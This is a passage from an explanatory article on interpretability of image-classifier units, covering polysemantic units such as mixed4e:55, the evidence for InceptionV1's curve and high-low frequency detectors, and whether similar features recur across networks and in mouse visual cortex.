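5. Run gradient ascent from each blurry image instead of from noise.

The groups come from real photographs, so they can be more natural than those a diversity term produces. For the label "movie theater", the method gives separate images of the rows of seats inside and of the front of the building by day and by night. But the method always makes ten groups, regardless of how many facets the unit has.

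Units in the first two layers showed no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the images for one unit differed in angle and colour, and in later layers they also differed in the number and kind of objects.

The puzzling cases were in fc6 and fc7, two layers near the output in which every unit is connected to every output of the previous layer. For unit 22 of fc6, the method kept producing something like a turtle with goggles, even when it started from averaged photographs of faces or cars. The unit's top 15 photographs include turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, so Nguyen and colleagues suggested that it detects "something underwater", which would make it multifaceted. But the larger set of 1,000 photographs also includes bells, human faces and trucks. When the researchers highlighted the pixels responsible, they often found curved outlines, so the unit might instead detect a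 shape like a pair of goggles. They could not tell which description was right, or whether the unit was a true mixture.

The trucks are weaker evidence of a mixture than they seem. The 50,000 photographs include only 50 for each label, and ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so even a perfect turtle detector would have at least 750 photographs from other classes among its top 1,000. Similarly, the network's "ostrich" output also responded strongly to leopards and lizards, but at most 50 of its top 1,000 photographs could come from the ostrich class.

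### Cats, cars and other mixtures

The best-known mixed unit is mixed4e:55. In 2017 the main article of *Feature Visualization* presented it as a strange mixture that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. In 2020 Olah and colleagues wrote that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that the unit responds to a cue shared by cats and cars. In the optimized images they found a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, but no subtle feature common to all of them. Headlights are an obvious candidate for a shared cue because they are placed much like a cat's eyes, but the legs are the best evidence against them, since a leg has nothing like a pair of eyes. Still, the claim rests on what people could recognize in the images, and Olah and colleagues did not trace the unit's incoming weights in the essay to support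 it.

Their claim and the 2017 appendix can both be true, because the appendix says only that the different things that excite a mixed4e unit are "usually still visually similar". But the two publications differ in emphasis. A reader of the appendix would expect most odd pairs to look alike, as sombreros and satellite dishes do, while the 2020 essay describes polysemantic units as common and as a major obstacle to studying circuits. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the weight between them could stand for any of 25 connections. Neither publication reports how many units are of each kind.

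Researchers have reported similar units in other ImageNet-trained networks. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows one that responds to dog noses and metal poles. That unit is in the PyTorch version of InceptionV1, which uses batch normalization and has different weights, so its unit numbers do not match those in the Distill catalogues. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) reports several mixed units in Inception V3, a later design. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit in ResNet-50 that responds to digital clocks and cauliflower.

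| Things that excite the unit | Network | Layer | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat faces, cat legs, fronts of cars | InceptionV1 | mixed4e | 55 |
| Dog noses, metal poles, perhaps boats | InceptionV1 (PyTorch version) | inception5a | 233 |
| Apples, sports | Inception V3 | Mixed 7b | 35 |
| Toilet paper rolls, the face of one dog breed | Inception V3 | Mixed 7b | 27 |
| Peacocks, vans | Inception V3 | Mixed 7b | 5 |
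| A yellow dog, a bathtub | AlexNet-style | fc6 | 461 |
| Digital clocks, cauliflower | ResNet-50 | Last but one | 1660 |

These pairs have no obvious similarity, but some may have one that nobody has noticed. For instance, a wet nose and a metal pole both shine, and apples and playing fields are often green.

None of these units responds to both a dog breed and a food, and a search found no published example of one that does. One may exist, since nobody has described most of the units in these networks. The "chihuahua or muffin" picture puzzles mix photographs of dogs' faces with photographs of muffins, and the task is to label each whole picture, so they don't show what any single unit responds to. Each label's score depends on many units, so a network could confuse the two even if no unit responded to both. It could also label every picture correctly despite having such a unit, if other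 units distinguished dogs from muffins.

### Telling a shared cue from a mixture

Diverse visualizations can show that no single thing in a unit's pictures is necessary to excite it. If an image of a cat without a car excites mixed4e:55, and so does an image of a car without a cat, then neither is necessary. All the pictures of the fur unit shared a texture that was easy to see, but these images might share something small that a person would overlook, such as a particular curve or a patch of shine. The diversity term can also add irrelevant details, and ascent may miss something that excites the unit.

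Another test is to examine the sombrero unit's full range of activations. If the unit detects a wide, round shape, then plates, cymbals and other hats should excite it more strongly the more closely they match that shape. A unit that truly mixes sombreros and dishes would respond weakly to poor examples of each, but would not be expected to respond to a cymbal. The appendix does not report this test for the sombrero unit. The result would depend on the photographs available, and weak responses are hard to interpret because many small inputs can add up to a weak response. The test also requires guessing the shared cue before looking for objects that have it.

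The incoming weights can help even when nobody has a guess. Hesse and colleagues measure how much each unit in the previous layer contributes to the response, by multiplying its activity by the effect that a small change in it would have. They average these contributions over the photographs for one label, do the same for a second label, and compare the two lists:

$$\cos(\mathbf c_A,\mathbf c_B)=\frac{\mathbf c_A\cdot\mathbf c_B}{\lVert\mathbf c_A\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf c_B\rVert}$$

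Suppose that earlier units for round outlines, raised centres, straw and metal contribute 3, 2, 1 and 0 to a unit's response when the photograph shows a sombrero, and 3, 2, 0 and 1 when it shows a satellite dish. The cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions is 13/14, or about 0.93, because the response comes mostly from the same inputs in both cases. Now suppose that units for eyes, whiskers, curved edges and shiny metal contribute 3, 2, 1 and 0 for cats, and 0, 0, 1 and 3 for cars. The cosine similarity is then about 0.08.

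Hesse and colleagues count a unit as polysemantic if the cosine is below 0.5, a cut-off they chose partly because it gave reasonable results. Their main example, a unit for digital clocks and cauliflower, scores 0.47, so a slightly stricter cut-off would have excluded it.

The comparison can also make a unit that detects one thing look mixed, or hide the mixing in a unit that detects several. The dog-head unit has a separate pathway for each direction the head faces, so the cosine could be near zero even though both cases are dog heads. A unit that gets most of its input from mixed4e:55 would have similar contributions for cats and cars, because the mixing happened one layer earlier. Tracing the contributions back through several layers would help with both problems, but it takes more work and may turn up more mixed units.

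*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) sorts individual photographs instead of labels. It takes the 100 photographs that most excite a ResNet unit and divides them into two groups according to which units in the previous layer contributed. One unit's photographs separate into lipstick and boars, and another's into a hairy dog and a maze. A third unit's separate into dark round objects and birds' wings, but both groups have white spots, so this unit may detect spots on a dark background. The researchers set the number of groups to two, so getting two groups isn't evidence that a unit detects two different things. Someone still has to look at the groups and decide whether they have anything in common.

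Sorting by contributions does avoid dividing photographs by differences that are irrelevant to the unit. Another of their units responds to vegetation on the horizon. Sorting its photographs by the activity of the whole layer can separate those with aeroplanes from those with boats, which have nothing to do with this unit. O'Mahony and colleagues sort photographs by whole-layer activity, and their results also depend on how different two groups have to be to count as separate. At their usual setting, the photographs for an underwater unit in Inception V3 divide into scuba divers and general underwater scenes such as coral. At a slightly looser setting, they form a single group. The researchers suggest that concepts may vary continuously, in which case there may be no correct number of groups.

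In InceptionV1, a car detector in layer mixed4c feeds several units in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. This is the strongest evidence that mixing different objects in one unit serves a purpose. Visual similarity cannot easily explain it, because the network had already separated cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and argue that it saves units.

A unit can also look mixed because the observer lacks the right concept. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives an example from physics. Someone finds a neuron that responds more when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, and concludes that it must be polysemantic. In fact it tracks entropy, which rises in both cases. The tests above cannot rule out a similar shared concept for cats and cars, although each failed attempt to find a common cue makes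 one less likely.

### How common are true mixtures?

O'Mahony and colleagues found some degree of mixing in most of the units they analysed in one late layer of Inception V3, but gave no count. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to measure mixing automatically in ResNet-50. Their index is high if the image patches that most excite a unit form separate groups, if the groups match different labels, and if a program that links images to text can give each group a distinct description. Units in the last block of layers scored higher than units in the previous block.

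This result fits the 2017 observation that mixed units become more common in later layers, but there are two reasons for caution. First, units near the output tend to respond to whole objects, so their groups may match labels better even if the units are no more mixed. Second, Gupta and Kumar check whether the groups are clearer than chance would produce by comparing the data with randomly rotated copies. Rotation preserves all distances between points, so the copies have the same groups as the original, and this part of the index should hardly distinguish real groups from chance ones. Gupta and Kumar also pasted patches from a unit's groups into other photographs and found that these raised its response more than random patches did. This confirms that the patches excite the unit, but patches with a shared cue would also excite it.

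Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of their scene-trained ResNet, along with the program's ten-label descriptions. They judged that 40 units, or 31 per cent, responded to at least some unrelated things. Another 28 had descriptions whose words seemed unrelated, but the images that activated them shared a look, as with the vertical rails. So about two in five of the 68 units with jumbled-looking descriptions turned out to detect something coherent. These are two researchers' judgements about one layer of a network not trained on ImageNet, and they may have missed a common cue in some of the 40.

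## How strong is the evidence that a unit detects what its name says?

The Circuits team examined the ten curve detectors in mixed3b and the fifteen high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a much more closely than the other families. The team expected to spend about a week on the curve detectors but spent months. These 25 units probably have the best-supported names in the InceptionV1 catalogues, so they show how strong the evidence for a name can get.

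The name "curve detector" can mean that curves excite the unit, that little else does, or that the network uses the unit to detect curves. Each meaning needs its own evidence. If a unit responded equally to curves and faces, the name would be misleading even though curves do excite it. A unit could also respond only to curves without later layers using it.

The team drew similar distinctions, claiming that curves cause the response ("causality"), that the units respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures ("generality"), that they have no meaningful second function ("purity"), and that the ten units together cover all angles.

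### Pictures, photographs and clocks

*Zoom In* gives seven arguments that ten units in the layer mixed3b detect curves, and none of the arguments is specific to curves. Olah and colleagues chose curves partly because a curve is only a small step beyond an edge. Almost everyone accepts that the first layer contains edge filters, but many doubt that later layers contain detectors for ears or cars. Curves are also easy to draw, and mixed3b is close enough to the pixels that someone can trace a unit's inputs all the way back to them.

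Feature visualization provides the most direct evidence that curves excite the units. It reliably produces curves, even with the diversity term. The pictures also contain short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, so a plain curve is not quite what excites these units most. The team called this "combing" and could not explain it. It may occur because many curves in photographs have such lines, as with the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face, or it may be a side effect of how the network builds line detectors.

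The photographs that most excite a curve detector contain curves at the expected angle. But many of the top photographs for mixed3b:379, the unit the team studied in most detail, show clocks, and a clock detector would have similar top photographs.

To find out what in a photograph was responsible, the team calculated how much each mixed3a unit contributed to the response. For channel $c$ at offset $(i,j)$, the contribution is the weight multiplied by the input:

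$$A_c(i,j)=w_{k,c}(i,j)\;g_c(x+i,\,y+j)$$

The contributions and the constant add up to the unit's value before the network sets negative values to zero. This is only approximately true for the curve detectors, because their inputs pass through a bottleneck layer that also sets negative values to zero. The team then used feature visualization to draw the combination of mixed3a units that had contributed. The drawings showed curves, which supports the name "curve" over "clock".

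### Eight hundred images labelled by hand

The team also sampled the whole range of responses, not just the strongest. Mixed3b:379 averages about −200 before the network removes negative values, and it responds in only 11 per cent of cases. Among those cases, responses become exponentially rarer as they get stronger.

| Value of mixed3b:379 | What the images typically contain |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the unit's picture |
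| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, at a slightly wrong angle or otherwise imperfect |
| Near zero | Straight lines or no arc, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

This gradual change is good evidence against a second function, because if the unit also responded weakly to, say, lettering, then lettering should appear among the images that weakly activate it.

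Nick Cammarata tested whether a supposed curve detector responds to curves by labelling more than 800 images without seeing how strongly the unit responded to them. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves at an opposing angle. The sample contained the same number of images from each band of activation, because strong responses would otherwise have been too rare to study. The labels separated cleanly by activation, and curves had the highest activations.

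However, strong responses are so rare that most images labelled as curves come from the bands where the unit responds weakly or not at all, once each band is weighted by how common it is. Suppose that a very selective unit responds strongly to 1,000 patches out of a million, and that 900 of those contain the right curve. Another 890,000 patches do not excite it, and the labeller marks 1 per cent of them as curves. That is 8,900 patches, almost ten times the number of curves among the strong responses. The unit may be an excellent detector if those labels are errors, but it misses most curves of its kind if they are correct. The team could not separate labelling errors from real curves well enough to publish a precision-recall curve, which shows how many of a detector's responses are correct and how many true cases it detects.

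Instead, the team weighted each image by the strength of the response. Let $p(a)$ be how common activation $a$ is, and let $q(a)$ be the fraction of images at that activation labelled as curves or imperfect curves. Their share of the unit's total output is:

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty a\,p(a)\,q(a)\,da}{\int_0^\infty a\,p(a)\,da}$$

This measure gives more weight to rare, strong responses. In an exponential distribution with mean $m$, for example, only 5 per cent of responses exceed $3m$, but they make up 20 per cent of the summed response. This weighting is reasonable because a strong response affects the next layer more than a weak one does.

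By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the output of mixed3b:379. That is much less impressive than the photographs suggest, since nearly half of the output comes from images in which Cammarata saw no suitable curve. The team attributed this portion to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the unit by mistake. They had some grounds for this, since drawings of the contributions revealed faint curves in many of the images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated. He had also looked at so many curves that he began to see afterimages and could not always tell whether a faint curve was really there.

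The drawings are not an independent check, though, because much of the unit's input comes from smaller curve detectors. A drawing of whatever activated the unit will tend to contain curves, whether or not a person would see one in the photograph. A second labeller who had not worked on the theory could have compared the faint curves with equally faint patterns in images that did not activate the unit.

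### Drawn curves and turned photographs

Photographs have no labels giving the angle and radius of their curves, so the team drew its own curves, as neuroscientists do when they study the visual cortex, and varied both properties systematically. The most effective drawings excited the units up to 24 standard deviations above their average response to ImageNet. Changing the colours or filling in the shape made little difference.

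The curve units respond to curves of many radii, and somewhat to straight edges (curves of infinite radius) within a narrow band of angles, so they might detect any contour at the right angle. To test this, the team drew corners and gradually rounded them. A sharp corner excites a unit when either side lines up with part of the preferred curve, and excites it more when the whole corner roughly fits. The maximum response rises at each step as the corner becomes rounder. There would be no reason to expect this pattern from a unit that detected any edge at roughly the right angle.

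In the same drawings, tiny changes in angle or curvature, barely visible to a person, can change the units' response by several standard deviations, so the team called the units fragile. "Curve detector" is therefore a fair description of what excites them, but they may not respond to every suitable curve. The evidence is also limited because the drawings varied only two properties at a time.

In the joint tuning test, the team rotated photographs that excited one curve detector. That unit's response gradually faded as the next unit's in the family grew, so the units detect rotated versions of the same thing. This is stronger evidence than a single unit's behaviour, because if mixed3b:379 responded to clocks rather than curves, rotating a clock would not be expected to activate the other units in order.

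The ten units cover the full circle less evenly than "all angles" suggests. They leave two large gaps and some smaller ones, which double-curve units partly fill. Gorton later used sparse autoencoders to find more curve features in the gaps, and Fel, Jacobs and colleagues concluded in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) that the ten units all read from one continuous set of curves.

### Reading the circuit and rebuilding it

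The remaining arguments depend on the weights. Line detectors and the smaller curve detectors in mixed3a supply much of a curve detector's input. If a smaller detector responds most strongly to a slightly different angle, its weights are often stronger towards the end of the arc that it fits better. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a similar progression from lines to curves in a network with a very different design.

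The weights show how the response arises and help show whether anything else could cause it. A curve detector with a second function would probably need a second set of large weights, and Olah and colleagues found no sign of one. They acknowledged many smaller weights that they did not understand. Small weights can matter if enough of their input units respond together, so the evidence counts only against second functions with a simple, concentrated cause.

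Only one of the seven arguments concerns how the network uses the curve detectors. Later layers use them to build detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces, with the weights arranged as one would expect for those shapes.

The most demanding test was to rebuild the curve detectors. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial version by hand, using their theory of how the circuit works instead of copying the trained values. A small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, according to Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020). Edge filters feed rough line detectors, which feed better line detectors and detectors for small curves, and these feed the full curve detectors. At each step, the positive weights follow the shape that the next unit should detect.

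The artificial version has around 50,000 weights, but most of its units are rotated copies of others, so only about 1,000 weights need to be understood separately.

Cammarata and colleagues showed the same drawn curves to the network's original curve detectors and to artificial units whose weights they had written by hand. The artificial units approximated the originals across a range of radii and angles but were less tolerant of changes in colour and texture. The reconstruction therefore supports the team's account of how the network assembles a curve, but leaves part of the "generality" claim unexplained. This omission is significant because real photographs contain many colours and textures. Still, writing weights that work is a much better test of the account than offering a plausible explanation of the existing weights, which is easy to do.

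### What each argument supports

| Argument | Curves excite the unit | Little else excites it | The network uses it for curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Strong support | Some, from the diverse pictures | None |
| Photographs | Good support, with a check for clocks and the like | The best support, if sampled across the whole range | None |
| Drawn curves | Strong support | Some, but only against the shapes drawn | None |
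| Joint tuning | Strong support | A little | None |
| Incoming weights | Good support | Some, limited by the small weights | None |
| Downstream use | None | None | Good support |
| Hand-written replacement | Good support | A little | None |

The ratings are a judgement, but the evidence that curves excite the units is clearly stronger than the evidence that little else does. Six arguments support the first claim, and they differ enough that they are unlikely to fail together. Olah and colleagues are careful about the second claim, saying only that other causes must be rare or produce weaker responses.

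Only one of the seven arguments addresses how the network uses the curve detectors, and it covers only the next layers. Weights can show that a circle detector takes input from curve detectors, but not how much the network's final labels depend on that input. None of the arguments involves removing the curve detectors and checking which photographs the network then gets wrong, which would be a more direct test of what they are for.

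### Fine texture beside smoothness

The high-low frequency detectors are a useful second case because nobody expected them. The team hoped to find curves and could have read them into ambiguous pictures, but it did not expect a unit that detects a boundary between fine detail and smoothness. When it used the diversity term to vary the pictures of mixed3a:136, all of them still showed the contrast in frequency. The photographs that most strongly activate the unit include a microphone's lattice and a hummingbird's head feathers, both in front of a blurred background.

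In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert and colleagues measured how units responded to drawn patches with fine waves on one side and broad waves on the other. They varied the angle of the boundary and the ratio between the two frequencies to produce tuning curves, which plot a unit's response against a property like these. Each of the fifteen units responded within a limited range of angles, and together these ranges covered the full circle.

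The network could have built such units in at least two ways. It could combine earlier units that already detect a contrast in texture at some angle, or it could place texture units with no preferred angle on opposite sides of the boundary. These two methods would produce different weights. The weights from an earlier contrast unit should be positive in a stripe along the boundary, while those from a plain texture unit should be positive on one side and negative on the other.

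The weights mostly show the second pattern. Even conv2d2:181, which responds to contrasts in texture, has no such stripe in its connection to mixed3a:70. It is one more source of evidence for fine detail.

To simplify the weights, Schubert and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization, a method that approximates a large table of numbers with a few recurring patterns. For detector $k$, input unit $c$ and position $(i,j)$, the approximation is:

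$$w_{k,c}(i,j)\;\approx\; u_c\,S_k(i,j)\;+\;v_c\,T_k(i,j),\qquad u_c,\,v_c\ge 0$$

The numbers $u_c$ measure how much each input unit belongs to one group, and $v_c$ how much it belongs to the other. These numbers are the same for all the detectors. Detectors differ only in the maps $S_k$ and $T_k$, which show where detector $k$ has positive or negative weights for each group.

Feature visualization produced a finely detailed image for one group and a smooth one for the other. The researchers then tested both groups on synthetic images of single-frequency waves. One group responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, mostly regardless of the waves' angle.

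The two maps are close to opposites, so $T_k\approx -S_k$. Let $H$ and $L$ be the responses of the high-frequency and low-frequency groups, and suppose that $S_k$ is 1 on the left half of the patch and −1 on the right. The detector's output is then:

$$h=\max\big(0,\;(H_{\text{left}}-L_{\text{left}})-(H_{\text{right}}-L_{\text{right}})\big)$$

With $H=1$ and $L=0$ for fine texture, and the reverse for smoothness, the four possible patches give:

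| Left | Right | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Smooth | 2 | 2 |
| Fine | Fine | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth | Smooth | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth | Fine | −2 | 0 |

The detector does not respond to a uniform patch of either kind, and it responds to only one of the two boundaries. Rotating the map $S_k$ gives a detector for another angle.

The factorization looks tidier than it would without the network's bottleneck, a narrow layer before mixed3a that forces many detectors to share a few combinations of inputs. The researchers also asked for the two strongest factors, so the number of factors is not a finding. Two other results do support their account. Each factor responded as predicted to waves not used in the calculation, and the researchers recovered similar factors in networks without this bottleneck.

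The evidence that these units respond to little else is weaker than it is for the curve detectors. The published photographs are only those that activate the units most strongly, and there is no equivalent of Cammarata's 800 labels to describe weaker responses. The units may also prefer certain colours, since the fine side of the pictures contains only greens and magentas, and the high-frequency group responds slightly to bright versions of those colours.

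The evidence about how the network uses these units is better, but it supports a different name, because the network mainly uses them to help find object boundaries. "High-low frequency detector" is a good description of what excites them, but not of their purpose.

### The ordinary entry

These two families contain fewer than one in 200 of the units in InceptionV1's twelve main layers. The team says it spent a few minutes on many of the other units in the taxonomy. The evidence for such an entry is usually a picture and a set of photographs, and perhaps the strongest weights.

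The team thought that the picture and the photographs together were often sufficient evidence, because each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. Olah gives the example of mixed4b:409. The photographs suggest a dog-head detector, but they would also fit a detector for snouts or for a kind of fur found only on heads. The picture contains eyes, a snout and fur arranged as they would be on a head, which favours the dog-head interpretation.

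The team also reported that it understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, and that months of further work added detail without overturning that reading. This is encouraging, but curves are an easy case. The high-low frequency detectors confused the team at first, as did the unit mixed4a:406. That unit looked like an upward curve detector with odd responses at two other angles, and someone who spent only five minutes on it might have labelled it a curve detector. Photographs then showed that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant. The team decided that "detector of tilted circles" was a better description, but acknowledged that the choice between a shape and an object is partly subjective in that layer.

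In his 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80 per cent coverage in early vision. If early vision means the taxonomy's five layers, the estimate amounts to around 845 of the 1,056 units there and about 2,150, or roughly a quarter, of the other 9,000. The estimate is the team's own, and "quite well" has no fixed standard. Readers also cannot tell from a taxonomy entry whether it took months of work or a few minutes.

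### Hand-picked units

The units with the best evidence may also be unusually easy to understand. The team chose curves because they were simple to draw and close to the pixels, and it wrote about high-low frequency detectors because they turned out to have a simple explanation. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relies too much on intuition about examples and single neurons, which has sometimes led to misleading conclusions. Visual inspection makes it easy to select the clearest cases, and we can generalize from one unit to the network only if that unit is representative.

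Circuits can also look meaningful by chance. There are 256 × 480, or 122,880, pairs of units between mixed3a and mixed3b, so someone who searches their connections for meaningful patterns will probably find a few by luck and can then invent an explanation for them. The evidence for the curve circuit is fairly strong because the same pattern recurs, with the appropriate rotation, across the family, and because the hand-written version works. The evidence is much weaker for a circuit that someone has found only once and described from its largest weights.

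Olah and colleagues reply that claims about circuits are falsifiable. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights, and a wrong prediction counts against the explanation. They accept that such claims cover only a small part of a network, but they prefer small claims that can be proven wrong over broad ones that are hard to test.

Olah reports that when the team removed a unit in the dog-head circuit that detects a head and neck facing right, the network misclassified animals facing right. This is evidence that the network uses the unit, which the seven arguments for curves don't provide. Its strength depends on what happened with animals facing left, since removing any useful unit is likely to cause some mistakes. If the circuit works as described, removing this unit should cause more mistakes on animals facing right than on animals facing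 left.

Editing weights provides good evidence that the explanations can be tested, but it doesn't show that the units are representative, because a team can pick a favourable unit, make a risky prediction about it and be right. Testing representativeness would require choosing units at random, writing down what each one seems to detect, and putting every name through the same tests, including names for units that looked hard to interpret. With a random sample of 100 units, the estimated share of names that pass would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points. This would take many years at the pace of the curve project, but testing units with drawn stimuli, photographs from the whole range of activations and a few weight edits would catch many of the bad names much faster.

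## Do the same families appear in other networks?

InceptionV1 is long out of date as a classifier, so its catalogues matter more if other networks develop the same detectors. The third claim in *Zoom In*, which Olah and colleagues call universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks, even those trained for different tasks.

They explained why universality matters with a comparison to biology, where it would make little sense to study cells in general if every species had cells with completely different parts. If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers can compile one table of visual features and look for its entries in any model. If it is mostly false, they will have to pick a few important networks and hope that these don't change every year. Or some lessons might transfer between networks while others don't.

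Hardly anyone disputes the claim for the first layer, because networks trained on natural images reliably learn Gabor filters there. The disagreement is about later layers. In 2020 the team called its own evidence "anecdotal" because it had not yet put enough work into comparing networks. It suspected that universality was true, but it could not say whether the few early families it kept finding were typical or exceptional.

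### What the Circuits team found

*Zoom In* shows curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, a 50-layer residual network. Olah and colleagues also reported curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully. In 2021 *High-Low Frequency Detectors* added more networks and gave the depth at which the family appears, measured as the layer's position divided by the number of layers.

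| Network | Curve detectors shown | High-low frequency detectors shown | Depth of the high-low family | Weights separate into fine and smooth groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | Yes | Yes | 33% | Yes |
| AlexNet | Yes | Yes | 29% | Yes |
| ResNetV2-50 | Yes | Yes | 29% | Yes |
| VGG19 | Yes | Yes | Not given | Not reported |
| InceptionV4 | No | Yes | 33% | Not reported |
| InceptionV3 | No | Through its weights | Not given | Yes |
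| AlexNet trained on Places | No | Three candidates | Not given | Not reported |

The depths agree closely, but the comparison is coarse because AlexNet has only eight layers with weights. Moving the family by one layer would change its relative depth by more than ten percentage points. In each network, the detectors are single units and the family covers the full circle, although the exact angles differ.

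The weights are better evidence than the pictures. In AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, the two strongest factors in the weights again correspond to fine detail and smoothness, and their maps are close to opposites. Olah and colleagues wanted to test for shared circuits by finding the same features over several layers of several networks and then showing that the same weights connect them. This result is a partial version of that test, covering one step of one circuit. For curve detectors in other networks, *Zoom In* shows only pictures.

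Nearly all of these networks were trained on ImageNet. The exception in the table is the AlexNet trained on photographs of scenes, where the team found candidates for three orientations. The team expected most practical image datasets to produce the family, but could imagine an artificial dataset that would not.

Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, tested the effect of the training photographs more broadly. They trained VGG-type networks on different collections of natural images and compared the networks' weights rather than their responses. For each layer, they separated differences between positions from differences between channels, then calculated the main patterns of variation in the weights. Over a range of layers, these patterns looked the same whichever collection the network had learned from, which makes it less likely that the early families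 are peculiar to ImageNet. But the comparison describes each layer as a whole, and two layers can share these patterns without having any units in common.

### Correlated units may detect different things

A quicker way to compare networks is to show both of them the same photographs and look for units that respond together. Researchers had found highly correlated units in different networks well before 2020. Let $a_{i,x}$ and $b_{i,x}$ be the responses of two units to photograph $i$ at position $x$, and let $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ be their averages. The correlation is:

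$$r=\frac{\sum_{i,x}(a_{i,x}-\bar a)(b_{i,x}-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,x}(a_{i,x}-\bar a)^2\,\sum_{i,x}(b_{i,x}-\bar b)^2}}$$

It is 1 if the two responses always rise and fall in proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

Olah and colleagues did not think such correlations were enough to show that two networks contain the same features. In their example, a fur-texture unit in one network and a dog-body unit in another will both respond to photographs of dogs, although they detect different things.

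A simplified case that ignores positions shows how large the effect can be. Of 1,000 photographs, 120 show dogs, the same share as in ImageNet, and 40 show other furry animals. The fur unit responds with strength 1 to only these 160 photographs, and the dog unit responds with strength 1 to only the 120 of dogs. Their correlation is about 0.85, which would look like a very good match. If the 1,000 photographs instead include 20 of dogs and 140 of cats, coats and rugs, the correlation falls to about 0.33, although neither unit has changed.

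Choosing each unit's best match doesn't remove the problem. If the second network has no unit for fur texture, its dog detector may well be the closest match to the first network's fur unit, and the fur unit may be the dog detector's closest match in return. Matching can also miss a real family. Two networks might each have ten curve detectors, but at angles that fall between each other's, so no unit has an exact partner. This could easily happen with InceptionV1, whose curve units leave gaps between angles that Gorton filled with combinations of units.

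Researchers can instead test each network separately for a named feature, with drawn images or by reading its weights. This takes far longer, which is probably why most large comparisons rely on correlation.

### Blur boundaries in AlexNet

One confirmation came in December 2019, less than three months before *Zoom In*, from research on a different question. *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity* described AlexNet units that respond to a boundary between a sharp region and a blurred one. Entezari and Bair had started from neurons in V4, a middle stage of the macaque visual system. Some of these neurons respond more to blurred shapes than to sharp ones, and nobody knew what they preferred in natural scenes.

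Entezari and Bair showed AlexNet 362 simple shapes at seven levels of blur. In the second convolutional layer, 28 of the 256 units responded more on average to shapes at some intermediate level of blur than to the sharpest or most blurred ones. Only seven passed a stricter version of this test. The researchers then searched about 36 million patches of photographs for those that most excited or most suppressed each unit. Several units responded most to out-of-focus areas. Unit 41 responded most to patches with a blurred or blank area at the lower left and fine texture at the upper right, and the reverse arrangement suppressed it most.

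The drawn shapes were a poor test for units like this because blurring a whole shape raises the response from one side of the patch and lowers it from the other, so the two effects can cancel. Entezari and Bair therefore looked through the photographs for all 256 units and judged by eye that 36 (14 per cent) mainly detect blur boundaries. Another 16 seemed to detect them as a secondary preference.

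The Circuits team found high-low frequency detectors in the same layer of AlexNet. The 14 per cent is more than twice the family's share of mixed3a in InceptionV1, but the definitions differ. For example, Entezari and Bair included a unit that prefers small red objects beside a featureless whitish area, where colour may matter as much as texture. Their count is subjective, and they planned to develop a numerical criterion. Even so, two groups with different questions and visualization methods described much the same kind of unit, so it is hard to dismiss the family as something the Circuits team read into its pictures.

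Entezari and Bair also explained it much as the Circuits team did, saying that a change in sharpness helps the network locate the object it has to label.

### A similar preference in mice

Entezari and Bair predicted that the visual cortex might contain such cells too, and suggested looking in V4. Neuroscientists have since reported something similar in mice, in the primary visual cortex, which is the first cortical area to process what the eyes see. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, used a method that closely resembles feature visualization with a diversity term:

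1. They recorded thousands of neurons while awake mice looked at 5,100 ImageNet photographs.
2. They trained an artificial network to predict how each neuron would respond to any image.
3. With this model they made 20 images for each neuron. The images had to differ from one another as much as possible, while each kept at least 85 per cent of the predicted response to the neuron's best image.
4. They showed the images to the same neurons in the live animals.

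In a test of 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced about 75 per cent of the response to the best image. That is somewhat below the prediction but still strong.

Many neurons had a receptive field in two parts. One part responded to almost any crop of a particular texture, while the other responded only to a fixed pattern. In about three quarters of the neurons, the texture part was tuned to finer detail than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues compare these neurons to high-low frequency detectors and suggest that both help to find the edges of objects. To test this, they filled the outlines and backgrounds of bird photographs with drawn stripes. Nearly all the modelled neurons responded most to an image with a boundary. For 39 per cent, the two sides of that boundary differed only in frequency, and for another 38 per cent they differed in both frequency and angle.

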